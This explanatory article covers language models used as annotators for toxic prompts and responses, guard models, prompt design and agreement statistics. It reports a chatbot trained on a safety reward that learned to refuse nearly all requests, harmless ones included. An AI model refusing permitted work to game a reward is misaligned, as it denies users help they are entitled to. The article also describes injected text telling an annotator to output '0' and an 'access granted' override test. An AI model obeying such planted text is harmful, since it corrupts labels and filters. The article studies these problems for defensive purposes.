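# Using language model annotators to label toxic prompts and responses for safety training data

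## What is being labelled, and what are the labels for?

Safety training data are texts that developers use to teach a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, or to teach a separate filter to catch them. Each item is a prompt (what a user typed), a response (what the chatbot wrote back) or both, with a label that in the simplest case is "toxic" or "not toxic". Annotators choose the label by following a written policy that defines what counts as toxic. For years the annotators were people, who read the items one by one. Developers now also give the policy and the text to a language model, called a model annotator, and use its answer as the label.

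The meaning of "toxic" varies between datasets. The label can cover an insult, a request for help with a burglary, or both, so a statistic about toxic items means little unless the reader knows which policy the annotators used.

### Prompts, responses and refusals

If a user asks a chatbot how to make a bomb and the chatbot declines, the prompt is toxic and the response is safe. If another user asks how to make a cake and the chatbot declines that too, the prompt and the response are both harmless, but the chatbot has still failed.

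The two questions come from the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a guard model, a classifier that checks prompts or responses for harmful content. Its developers included pairs like this in the training data so that the classifier would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm.

The prompt and the response need separate labels. If the whole bomb exchange is labelled "toxic", a chatbot trained on it learns to avoid a correct reply, and if it is labelled "safe", a prompt filter learns to let bomb questions through. In the cake exchange, the prompt and the response are both correctly labelled "safe", so a further label, for refusal, is needed to record what went wrong. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) treat refusal detection as a separate task, with the labels "refusal" and "compliance". One reason they give is that developers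 need it to measure over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. When their guard model detects a refusal, it sets the response label to "safe", whatever its safety classifier predicted.

A response to a toxic prompt can be safe without being a refusal. If someone asks how to get back at a neighbour, for example, the answer may talk them out of it. In *BeaverTails*, a large collection of questions and answers, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) allowed for this by having annotators judge whether each question and answer, taken together, were "risk-neutral". A good answer could therefore offset the risk in a question. The pairs labelled "safe" may include alarming questions, so these labels are unsuitable for training a prompt filter, which has to judge the question alone.

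Qwen Team compared guard models across public benchmarks and found that safety policies also differ more on prompts than on responses. The team suspects this is because some policies allow borderline prompts and rely on the chatbot to answer them well, while others block such prompts even if the answer would have been harmless.

### Three uses for a label

Guard models are the most direct use of the labels. A prompt guard checks the user's message before the chatbot answers, and a response guard checks the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers traditionally build a guard by curating thousands of safe and unsafe examples under a fixed policy and training a classifier to separate them. The classifier isn't given the text of the policy, so it can learn the policy only from the labelled examples, and it learns from any mistakes in the labels too. Training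 sets have grown well past thousands of examples. Qwen3Guard's has more than 1.19 million samples, about 41% of them prompts and 59% responses.

Developers also use labels to choose what a chatbot trains on. The simplest method is to delete data labelled harmful. Lucy Vasserman, an engineering manager at Google's Jigsaw unit, said in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, Perspective API, to reduce harmful training data and to evaluate their models' output. Developers can also use labels to select informative prompts. When Qwen Team prepared data for safety training, they had a small chatbot answer each harmful prompt eight times and discarded every prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. Such prompts offer no safe answer to compare with an unsafe one. The filtering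 left 13,700 samples for the version of the chatbot that reasons before it answers and 6,700 for the version that does not.

The comparison matters because the labels' remaining use is as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer, receives a score for it, and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Safety labels can supply the score. Qwen Team first tried giving a score of 1 if their guard model labelled both the reasoning and the final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. For the chatbot without reasoning, the rate of safe responses rose from 64.7% to 100%, as judged by WildGuard, a separate guard model. The chatbot achieved this by refusing far more often, with its refusal rate rising from 12.9% to 96.6%.

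The test set held 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the 96.6% refusal rate covers the whole set, the model must have refused at least about 135 of the harmless prompts, even if it refused every harmful one.

Fixing this required a label for refusals. In the second scheme, the reward was a helpfulness score from a separate model, capped at −10 for unsafe answers and −5 for refusals. Refusing was still better than giving an unsafe answer, but it no longer beat a safe and useful one. Refusals fell to 5.3%, while WildGuard still classified 98.1% of the responses as safe. A large Qwen model, used as a second judge, put the figure at 86.5%. Since nine in ten of the test prompts were harmful, the model must have responded safely to most of the harmful prompts without refusing.

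### From rude comments to requests for help

The term "toxic" came to chatbots from online comment sections. Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 to score comments, and it defined a toxic one as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave the discussion. This definition concerns manners and their effect on a conversation between people, and doesn't cover dangerous subjects such as bombs. Perspective was free and fast, and researchers came to use it on language models as well. Of the 223 papers that Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) sorted by use in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, 29 used it to filter the text that language models learn from, and 61 used it to grade the models or their outputs. Perspective scored short pieces of text in isolation, with no information about who was speaking to whom. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December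 31, 2026 as the last day of service.

With chatbots, the concern shifted from the tone of a message to what the sender could do with the reply. A request for a poison recipe is dangerous even if it is polite, so definitions broadened to cover more kinds of harm. The 14 harm categories in BeaverTails include offensive language, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and terrorism. Qwen3Guard's policy adds copyright violation and, for prompts only, jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a chatbot out of its rules. At least one recent policy drops the original meaning of toxicity. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware on its guard model for prompts, describes a user swearing at the chatbot, which Perspective's definition would clearly count as toxic. The guard scores this near zero, and the report calls that correct because an insult does not ask the chatbot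 to do anything harmful.

Filters developed when moderation focused on online comments did badly on chatbot traffic. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) collected 10,166 prompts that real users had typed into a public demo of the open-source chatbot Vicuna in March and April 2023. It defined toxic content as offensive, sexist and hateful content and some other undesired material, and it labelled jailbreaks separately. Measured against human labels and run at their recommended settings, OpenAI's moderation tool found 11.7% of the toxic prompts and Perspective found 2.7%.

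Neither tool was trigger-happy. When Perspective flagged a prompt it was right 90.9% of the time, and OpenAI's tool was right 84.3% of the time. They recognised open abuse when they met it and passed over nearly everything else. Lin and colleagues put this down to form: people on social media state their views outright, whereas people at a chatbot ask questions and give instructions, and the harm can sit inside a friendly-looking request. Jailbreaks were the extreme case, and Perspective caught 1.2% of them. Nor was the cure simply more data of the old kind. The same small language model, trained on a combination of six earlier datasets, reached an F1 score of 42.7 on ToxicChat. Trained on ToxicChat's own examples, it reached 72.1. (F1 combines the share of toxic items found with the share of flags that are right, and 100 is perfect.)

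Those results are now out of date. On the same scale, OpenAI's 2023 tool scored 20.6 and Perspective 5.3, while the larger HaloGuard model of July 2026 scores 84.5. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard from October 2026 that was trained on ToxicChat's own training examples and scores 83.7. A specialised guard is not necessary. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports 81.0 for gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose model given only a short hand-written prompt.

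The remaining errors depend partly on how the labels are defined. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ. With the same predictions, its 4-billion-parameter version scores 69.5 on ToxicChat when controversial prompts count as unsafe (the strict setting) and 82.8 when they count as safe (the loose setting). The choice of setting also affects comparisons between models. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a lead of 8.9 points on ToxicChat over its strongest rival, but it includes Qwen3Guard only at the strict setting. Against the loose setting, the lead is 1.7 points.

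### Labels made by hand, and why developers wanted another way

Two collections show what the manual work looked like. For the earlier one, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack a chatbot by trying to talk it into saying something harmful. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end they rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers did not define "harmful", so each worker in effect applied their own labelling policy. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, roughly 80% of which came from about 50 people.

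The pairwise choices became training data for a preference model, which gives more harmful replies lower scores. Anthropic used the scores in two versions of the chatbot. One generated 16 replies and kept the two that scored as least harmful, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning to write replies that scored well.

BeaverTails, a year later, used a more regimented process. More than 70 crowdworkers with at least some college education checked question-answer pairs against the 14 categories, and a pair counted as safe only if it was clear of all of them. In a second stage, workers ranked several answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two rankings can differ, since accurate instructions for making methamphetamine would be very helpful and very harmful. A quality-control team rechecked the work. The reported total of 333,963 labelled pairs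 includes repeat labels for 99,734 distinct pairs, an average of 3.34 labels each. Ji and colleagues used part of the collection to train a guard model, as well as a reward model and a cost model that scored helpfulness and harm separately while they fine-tuned a chatbot.

So people could do this work at scale, but developers kept wanting larger datasets. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a corpus of 1,259,451 prompts in 46 languages, about twelve times the number of distinct pairs in BeaverTails. Human annotation is hard to expand that much, especially when the material is sensitive. Lin and colleagues labelled ToxicChat themselves, with some help from software, because real users' prompts may contain personal information that they did not want to show to crowdworkers. Annotators can also lack the necessary expertise. Ganguli and colleagues doubted that their workers could tell whether bomb-making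 instructions would actually work.

Ordinary traffic makes the problem worse, because most of it is harmless. In BeaverTails, 55% of the labels are "unsafe", but its questions came from people trying to provoke a chatbot. In ToxicChat, which sampled real user prompts, the base rate (the share of items that are toxic) was 7.1%. At that rate, an annotator has to read about 14,000 prompts to find 1,000 toxic ones.

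Toxic conversations are unpleasant to read. Anthropic's team worried about this, so they built a preview that let reviewers skip a conversation before opening it, and set up a shared chat channel and a well-being survey. Reviewers reported low levels of negative emotion, and some said the task was fun. But the survey was optional and the group was fairly small and well supported, so the results can't establish how months of such reading would affect someone.

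Policies also change, and this may be the pressure that manual labelling handles worst. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) imagine a healthcare start-up that wants its chatbot to explain general wellness but never to diagnose. A guard that learned to flag all serious medical questions will block the wellness advice, and correcting it takes new labelled examples and another round of training. They call the delay between a new requirement and an updated model "alignment lag". A model annotator shortens this delay because the policy is part of its input, and a developer can rewrite the policy in an afternoon. Such a model could also replace the guard, with no labelled dataset at all, which is roughly the purpose of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. But OpenAI concedes that it is slow and expensive to run on everything, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of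 good labels can still be more accurate.

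## How does a language model produce a toxicity label?

A model annotator produces a label the way it produces any other text, by continuing a prompt. The developer writes a prompt that contains the labelling policy, the item to be labelled and an instruction to reply in a fixed form, such as a single digit. A short program sends the prompt to the model, extracts the label from the reply and stores it. The program then repeats these steps for the next item, keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

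### Two published prompts

*Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) prints two such prompts in full. A security company had used them to have GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 label 6,941 questions and 28,194 chatbot responses. Three people labelled the same items, and Cheng and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on the combined labels.

The prompt for questions lists 15 numbered categories based on OpenAI's 2023 usage policy. They include malware and child sexual abuse material, but also political campaigning and tailored financial advice, so the policy is much broader than most people's idea of toxicity. Category 14 is "None of the above". The model must reply with one number, even when several categories apply. A request for malware that empties bank accounts fits "illegal activity", "generation of malware" and "fraudulent or deceptive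 activity", and the prompt has no rule for choosing between them. Two annotators can therefore detect the same harm but give it different labels.

The prompt for labeling responses is shorter. It contains the question, the response, and an instruction to output "1" if the response is toxic and "0" if it isn't, but it doesn't define "toxic". Staff gave the company's human annotators more guidance by briefing them on every category and showing them examples.

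One of the printed examples suggests how this difference can affect labels. A user asks for the website of the Dark Web, and the chatbot explains that networks such as Tor give access to it, then warns about illegal activity. A human annotator labelled the response toxic because it told the user how to get there. A language model labelled it non-toxic, with the explanation that it contained no harassment, threat or violence. Those are sensible tests for an abusive comment, but the company's policy also covered help with illegal activity. Cheng and colleagues attribute such differences to the subjectivity of toxicity and the varied backgrounds of annotators, but the missing definition seems at least as good an explanation.

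Both prompts also tell the model to "think step by step" and to return only the number. For the models of 2023, these instructions conflicted. Step-by-step prompting helps because the model writes out intermediate steps and bases its answer on them, but a model that returns only the number writes no steps. Newer reasoning models avoid the conflict by writing their reasoning in a separate channel before the answer. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a developer can ask for a bare 0 or 1 in the output channel while the model works through the policy in the reasoning channel.

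### From the policy to a stored label

The developer first writes the policy. OpenAI recommends four sections: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for violating and safe content, and four to six short examples near the boundary between the two. It also advises developers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually" and to specify which rule takes precedence when two conflict. The prompt with 15 categories has no rule for resolving such conflicts.

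The prompt must also specify what the model is judging. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early guard model from Meta that labels both prompts and responses. Its instructions specify whether to judge the user's messages or the chatbot's, and changing those few words is enough to switch tasks.

The text inserted into the prompt may itself contain instructions, such as a line in a jailbreak attempt telling any reader to answer "0". Developers therefore mark clearly where the text begins and ends. The prompts reproduced in *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guards that read a policy, put the policy for gpt-oss-safeguard in the developer message and the conversation in the user message. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, enclosed the policy and the conversation in separate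 tags and told the model to ignore any attempt inside them to change its role.

These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user message tried to make the model write "access granted" against the system message's instructions. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model passed 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, and both did worse than the general-purpose models they came from. The test used a chat setting, but annotation setups often put the item to be labeled in the user message too.

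The model can give its verdict as a single digit, which is quick to produce and easy to read, or as a structured record. Berlin and Swanda asked for a record with two labels, a confidence score from 1 to 5 and a reason of under 200 characters. OpenAI recommends asking for a short rationale because it makes the model reason more carefully, but warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt. A rationale can help a reviewer spot a mistake, but it is weak evidence of how the model reached its label.

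Some models also provide a probability. Llama Guard's reply starts with "safe" or "unsafe", and the developer can read the probability the model assigned to that word. *RePolicy* (2026) describes the same approach for Google's guard model ShieldGemma, in which the program converts the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" to probabilities and applies a cutoff of 0.5. A developer can store the probability as a soft label or change the cutoff.

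Next, the program has to parse the reply. The parsers in *RePolicy* read only the field reserved for the verdict, so safety words in the explanation can't change the label. A program that searched the whole reply for the word "unsafe" would get the wrong label from a reply such as "nothing here is unsafe".

A language model sometimes fails to produce a usable label. Its reply may break the required format or stop before the answer, or the model may refuse to discuss the material. When Inan and colleagues gave the labelling task to Llama 2 without further training, all its outputs were malformed. Current models fail much less often. In Berlin and Swanda's tests, under 1% of the outputs from the strongest models failed to parse, though the rate reached 4.8% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard on some combinations of category and definition. Their prompt included the instruction "Never refuse,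 warn, or disclaim", because a chatbot trained to avoid harmful subjects may otherwise refuse to label them.

Researchers treat the failures differently. Berlin and Swanda left them out of their comparisons, while Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, counted them as errors. Leaving them out is riskier when the labels are for training. If the model mostly refuses to label the most alarming texts, those texts disappear from the dataset, though recording them as safe would be worse. The developer can retry with another model or send the item to a person. OpenAI suggests writing an escalation route for ambiguous cases into the policy.

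### What more detailed instructions change

Adding category names and examples to the prompt can help a little even when a model has already been trained on the general task. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation dataset, whose categories differ from the ones it was trained on. Its area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 when the prompt also contained descriptions and two to four examples per category.

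Written criteria made a larger difference in an experiment from the same period. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, Hou (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 label 400 tweets from a collection of offensive language in two ways. In the first, the models received only a question about whether the tweet was "toxic or offensive". In the second, they followed written criteria that counted a tweet as toxic only if it was aggressive and explicitly aimed at someone else. The criteria gave one point for an insult or a slur and half a point for features that intensify it, such as a rhetorical question. A tweet whose author swore about their own curiosity scored a point for aggression but did not count as toxic, because it had no target.

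Without criteria, GPT-4 agreed with two human annotators on 62.8% and 73.8% of the tweets. With criteria, it agreed with two annotators on 87.0% and 89.5%. GPT-3.5 improved too, from 67.5% and 74.5% to 85.5% and 86.0%. The improvement remained when Hou used kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

Besides adding criteria, the second condition used different human annotators, both linguistics students with five hours of training. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the tweets, compared with 76.5% for the untrained pair. The models also received examples and separate prompts for each part of the judgement. Annotators who used the criteria agreed with those who didn't on only 66% to 76% of the tweets, so the criteria partly changed what was being measured rather than just clarifying an existing idea of toxicity. Both models are now obsolete, and the percentages are of historical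 interest.

### Rule documents of 300 lines

Berlin and Swanda took written criteria much further in May 2026. They argue that most disagreements between annotators come from gaps in the definition, and that a definition detailed enough to close those gaps is too long for a person to keep in mind. So they wrote a separate rule document for each category of harm and had a language model read the whole document every time it labelled a conversation.

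The document for harassment is more than 300 lines long. Under its definition, the model should flag a conversation only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. The rest covers the boundaries with neighbouring categories, worked examples and rulings on difficult cases. To write it, the team merged a public description, the human reviewers' workbook and an existing classification prompt, and resolved the contradictions between them.

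Each document defines two labels. "Intent" records an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and "content" records harmful material anywhere in the conversation. A request for a defamatory message about a coworker shows intent even if the chatbot refuses. If a user asks for a summary of a forum thread, the summary may contain harassment even though the user showed no harmful intent. These labels don't correspond exactly to a prompt label and a response label, because the model labels the conversation as a whole and harmful content can come from the user, the chatbot or a document the chatbot retrieved.

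Berlin and Swanda compared models with people on 392 conversations based on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing chatbots. Four people labelled every conversation using the full documents, and the comparison used the same three people throughout. The three models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the intent label for non-violent crime, the people were not unanimous in 301 cases per 1,000, compared with 84 for the models. The figures were 23 and 14 for hate speech, and 43 and 38 for harassment, a difference of about two conversations in the sample.

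Most of the result therefore comes from the large gap for non-violent crime, and a single disagreement may explain much of that gap. Piracy is a crime under the written rules, but in about 100 piracy cases, such as a question about how to download a copyrighted film for free, only one of the four annotators flagged the request. The people's disagreement rate of 301 per 1,000 corresponds to 118 conversations. If the annotator who flagged piracy was among the three in the comparison, the piracy cases account for roughly 100 of these, leaving about 18 other splits, while the models split on about 33 conversations in total. Berlin and Swanda see the piracy cases as evidence that people replace written rules with intuition. That's a fair reading, but a single reminder that piracy counts as a crime might have closed most of the gap.

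Each model judged one category at a time, whereas the human annotators tended to choose only the category that fit a conversation best. Asking them a separate yes-or-no question about each category might have prevented that error.

A second test used WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. For each category, Berlin and Swanda sampled 200 conversations that their existing system had flagged and 1,000 that it hadn't, then weighted the results to match ordinary traffic. Six models labelled each conversation twice, once with a paragraph-long definition and once with the full document. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 each of the other five models labelled differently from Claude Opus 4.6 for harassment intent.

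| Model | Paragraph definition | Full rule document |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3 | 2.8 |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction in disagreement of up to 57 times, comes from GPT-5.4 Mini. It is the best result among 30 comparisons across models, categories and the two labels. The weakest is Gemini's on hateful content, where disagreement fell from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000, a drop well within the margin of error.

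GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5.4 models, improved but still disagreed with Opus far more often than Mini did. In 93% of their disagreements over whether to flag a conversation at all, Nano flagged it and Opus did not. Nano flagged harmful words without applying the exceptions that followed in the long rule document. For example, it treated fictional characters as real targets and discussion of stereotypes as hate speech.

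### Consistency and correctness

The WildChat figures partly reflect how rare harassment is. It made up 0.88% of the traffic, and two models that flag almost nothing will agree on almost everything. The harassment document requires all three elements to be unambiguously present before the model flags a conversation. Berlin and Swanda credit the improvement to explicit exclusions, such as fiction without a real target and hostility towards the chatbot. Those exclusions settle real disputes, but they also reduce the number of positive labels on which models could disagree. Under the full document, the sample contained as few as 16 cases of harassment.

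Models can also agree on a bad rule. The first version of the harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures. Models following it missed 65% of the HarmBench conversations that people had labelled as harassment. Of the 26 misses, 17 were requests to invent defamatory material about named politicians. All four annotators had labelled nearly all of the missed conversations as harassment. A later version raised the F1 score from 0.47 to 0.65, but models following it still missed 48%. More consistent models would not have fixed this, because the fault was in the document.

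The comparison between models and people also depends on how the documents were written. An AI model drafted the revisions, and a person approved, changed or rejected them. To find weak passages, the team ran several models on the same conversations, looked for disagreements and revised the section responsible. This process produces text that models read consistently, and Berlin and Swanda then gave the same text to people. The comparison is a fair test of those documents, but it is weaker evidence of how people would do with guidelines written for human readers. Berlin and Swanda accept that better training would probably reduce some of the human errors, but argue that retraining annotators after every revision would cost too much.

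Both authors work for Cisco AI Defense, which sells filters of this kind, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have also withheld the rule documents because these describe harmful behaviour in detail, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison exactly. The paper also reports 191 remaining disagreements between the three strongest models, most of which the authors consider truly ambiguous. For example, when one user asked how people smoke meth, GPT-5.4 flagged the question as seeking help with drug use, while Opus treated it as a request for information. The rule document could support either reading.

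Models that agree on labels under one version of a policy may also change those labels when the policy is reworded. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four models on 150 records of AI agents at work, rewording policies without changing their meaning. Some verdicts changed, beyond the variation expected from rerunning the same prompt. GPT-5.4 Mini was the least sensitive to rewording under one policy and the most sensitive under another. Developers therefore need to test the particular wording they rely on.

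### Models that read the policy at run time

Any capable chatbot can read a policy in its prompt, but some models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, are trained specifically to apply one. OpenAI developed the training method for an internal tool, giving a model policies along with content to label and rewarding it when its judgements matched those of human experts. The aim was to teach the model to apply policies in general, so that a developer could later supply a new one.

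Labelling text according to written policies remains hard for language models. In OpenAI's internal test, a model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it labelled the text correctly under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did this 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it came from and 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI also found that each additional policy in the prompt slightly reduced accuracy. From early tests, it estimated that the ideal policy length was 400 to 600 tokens (units of text, usually a word or part of one), although the model could still give reasonable output with policies of around 10,000 tokens. Documents of 300 lines are longer than that ideal, but the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard handled Berlin and Swanda's documents nearly as well as the strongest models in most of their tests.

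Llama Guard's policy is only partly fixed, although OpenAI's guide lists it among the guard models with a fixed policy. An expert team at Meta labelled 13,997 prompts and responses under six categories. Meta trained the model on three quarters of them and kept the rest for testing, so those categories shaped how it labels text. But the model's prompt also lists the categories, and a developer can replace them. To train the model to account for missing categories, Inan and colleagues removed the violated categories from some training prompts and changed the correct answer to "safe".

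Qwen3Guard has a built-in policy and has not learned to apply other people's rules. When Feng and colleagues tested it on DynaBench, a benchmark of conversations with user-defined policies, its two larger versions caught only about 2% of the violations. They then trained a new guard, AdaGuard, from Qwen3Guard. Some training examples paired the same interaction with different policies, so that an action allowed in one example broke a rule in another. The 4-billion-parameter AdaGuard labelled 71.8% of DynaBench correctly, compared with 51.6% for the Qwen3Guard model of the same size.

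Other developers combine the approaches. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) and *SingGuard* (2026) describe guards with a default policy that an operator can narrow or extend at run time. The guard described in *Iris Content Guard* (November 2026) still uses a fixed policy, so it receives none when it labels a conversation. Six of the seven models compared with it receive a policy in the prompt.

A model trained to read policies may not follow their text. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking examples that violated a policy and deleting only the rules they broke, so that the correct label became "safe". The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B changed its label to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built for user-defined policies, did so in only 36%.

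## How is agreement between annotators measured?

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items that two annotators label the same way. Hou used it to compare GPT-4 with human annotators. Berlin and Swanda reported the equivalent number of disagreements per 1,000 conversations. Percent agreement is adequate for comparing annotators on one fixed collection, but it is misleading across collections because high agreement is easier to reach when toxic items are rare.

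Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the fraction of items on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the fraction expected if each labeled at random but kept their usual rate of toxic labels. If one annotator calls a share p₁ of the items toxic and the other a share p₂, then p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The denominator, 1 − p_e, is the gap between chance and perfect agreement, so a kappa of 0.7 means that observed agreement is 70% of the way from chance to perfect. Kappa is negative if the annotators agree less often than expected by chance.

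### A calculation with ToxicChat

Four researchers labelled ToxicChat, starting with a trial in which they all labelled the same 720 prompts. Lin and colleagues reported agreement of 96.11% and a toxicity rate of 7.22%. We can estimate kappa from these figures if we assume that 96.11% is the average agreement between pairs of annotators, which the paper does not specify, and that each annotator flagged about 7.22% of the prompts.

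Two people flagging 7.22% of prompts at random would both say "toxic" on 0.5% of them (0.0722²) and both say "not toxic" on 86.1% (0.9278²). That makes 86.6% agreement without any reading. Kappa is therefore (0.9611 − 0.8660) / (1 − 0.8660), or about 0.71. In whole prompts, and with the disagreements split evenly, a typical pair of annotators looks like this:

| | B: toxic | B: not toxic | Total |
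|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: toxic | 38 | 14 | 52 |
| A: not toxic | 14 | 654 | 668 |
| Total | 52 | 668 | 720 |

A and B agreed on 692 prompts, but they considered 654 of those harmless. A called 52 prompts toxic, and B agreed on 38 of them (73%).

If 96.11% is instead the share of prompts on which all four annotators agreed, pairwise agreement was higher and kappa was between 0.81 and 0.85. The paper also mentions 48 toxic examples in the trial, or 6.7%, and using that rate in the original calculation gives a kappa of 0.69. So 0.71 is a reasonable estimate, but its second decimal place is unreliable.

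### Several annotators, missing labels and ordered labels

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators who labelled the same items. Fleiss' kappa works for three or more, provided that every item has the same number of labels, though different people can label different items. It uses the same formula but calculates p_o and p_e differently. p_o is the share of annotator pairs who agreed on an item, averaged over all items. To get p_e, the researcher pools everyone's labels, finds each label's share of the total, squares the shares and adds them up.

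In *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023), three annotators labelled 3,000 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. They were unanimous on 2,750. On the other 250 they split two to one, so only one of the three possible pairs agreed. Average pairwise agreement was therefore (2,750 + 250/3) / 3,000, or 94.4%. About 20% of the responses were unsafe, which puts chance agreement at 67.7%. With these values, the formula gives 0.83, the figure in the paper.

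Real annotation projects are often less tidy. In one hate-speech dataset that Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, analysed, 7,912 people had each labelled about six of the items under study. Krippendorff's alpha can cope with gaps like these. Its formula works with disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole collection. Items can have different numbers of labels, but each needs at least two to contribute, since a single label has nothing to be compared with.

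Alpha can also weight some disagreements more heavily than others, which suits ordered labels. Suppose annotators choose between "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", as in Qwen3Guard. If the researcher numbers the labels 0, 1 and 2 and squares the differences, a disagreement between "safe" and "unsafe" counts four times as much as one between "safe" and "controversial". Ordinary kappa would count the two equally. When no labels are missing and the labels have no order, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are almost the same.

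### Why kappa falls when toxic items are rare

The next table shows three imaginary collections of 720 items. In each, two annotators disagree on 28 items, with each annotator alone calling 14 of them toxic. The collections differ only in how many items both annotators call toxic. The middle column reproduces the ToxicChat estimate.

| | Half toxic | ToxicChat's rate | Rarer still |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
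| Share each annotator calls toxic | 50% | 7.2% | 2.4% |
| Items both call toxic | 346 | 38 | 3 |
| Percent agreement | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50.0% | 86.6% | 95.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Agreement on toxic items | 96% | 73% | 18% |

As toxic items become rarer, chance agreement approaches 100% and the denominator of kappa shrinks, so each disagreement lowers kappa more. One extra disagreement lowers it by about 0.003 in the left-hand column, 0.01 in the middle column and 0.03 in the right-hand column.

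Statisticians call high agreement with low kappa the kappa paradox, and some regard it as a fault in the formula. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025) reports the statistician Kilem Gwet's objection that the overall share of each label is the wrong basis for estimating chance agreement. Kappa estimates chance agreement from all the labels, although annotators chose most of them by reading the item rather than by guessing.

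Prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa fixes chance agreement between two labels at 50%, whatever the base rate. The formula reduces to 2p_o − 1, which is percent agreement (p_o) on a different scale. Gwet's AC1 keeps kappa's formula but, for two labels, replaces the chance term with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the annotators call toxic. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that this term can never exceed 0.5. For ToxicChat it is 0.134, which gives an AC1 of 0.96. As toxic items become rarer, kappa's chance term rises towards 1, while AC1's falls towards 0.

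The adjustment can make a large difference. *Measuring agreement between decision support reminders* compared two sources of automated medical reminders. For a reminder about a recent high blood-sugar result, kappa was 0.28 and the prevalence-adjusted figure was 0.91. For a blood-pressure reminder, the two figures were 0.34 and 0.33. Kappa was low in the second case because the two sources disagreed often, and rarity had little effect.

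For safety data, though, the adjusted measures have a serious weakness: they can be high even when annotators rarely agree on which items are toxic. If two annotators each flag 7.22% of prompts at random without reading any of them, their kappa is zero, as it should be, but their prevalence-adjusted kappa is 0.73 and their AC1 is 0.85. In the right-hand column of the table, the annotators agree on only 3 of the 17 items that each of them calls toxic, yet AC1 is 0.96. Someone building a dataset of toxic prompts needs to know about that disagreement, and can see it in the low kappa.

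Measuring agreement on each label separately is a good supplement to kappa. If a is the number of items both annotators call toxic, b the number only the first calls toxic, and c the number only the second calls toxic, then agreement on toxic items is 2a / (2a + b + c). *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026) recommends reporting this measure for both labels, and includes a set of eye examinations where agreement was 94% on one answer and 22% on the other. Publishing the whole two-by-two table is even better, because readers can then compute any measure they prefer.

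### How well people agree on safety labels

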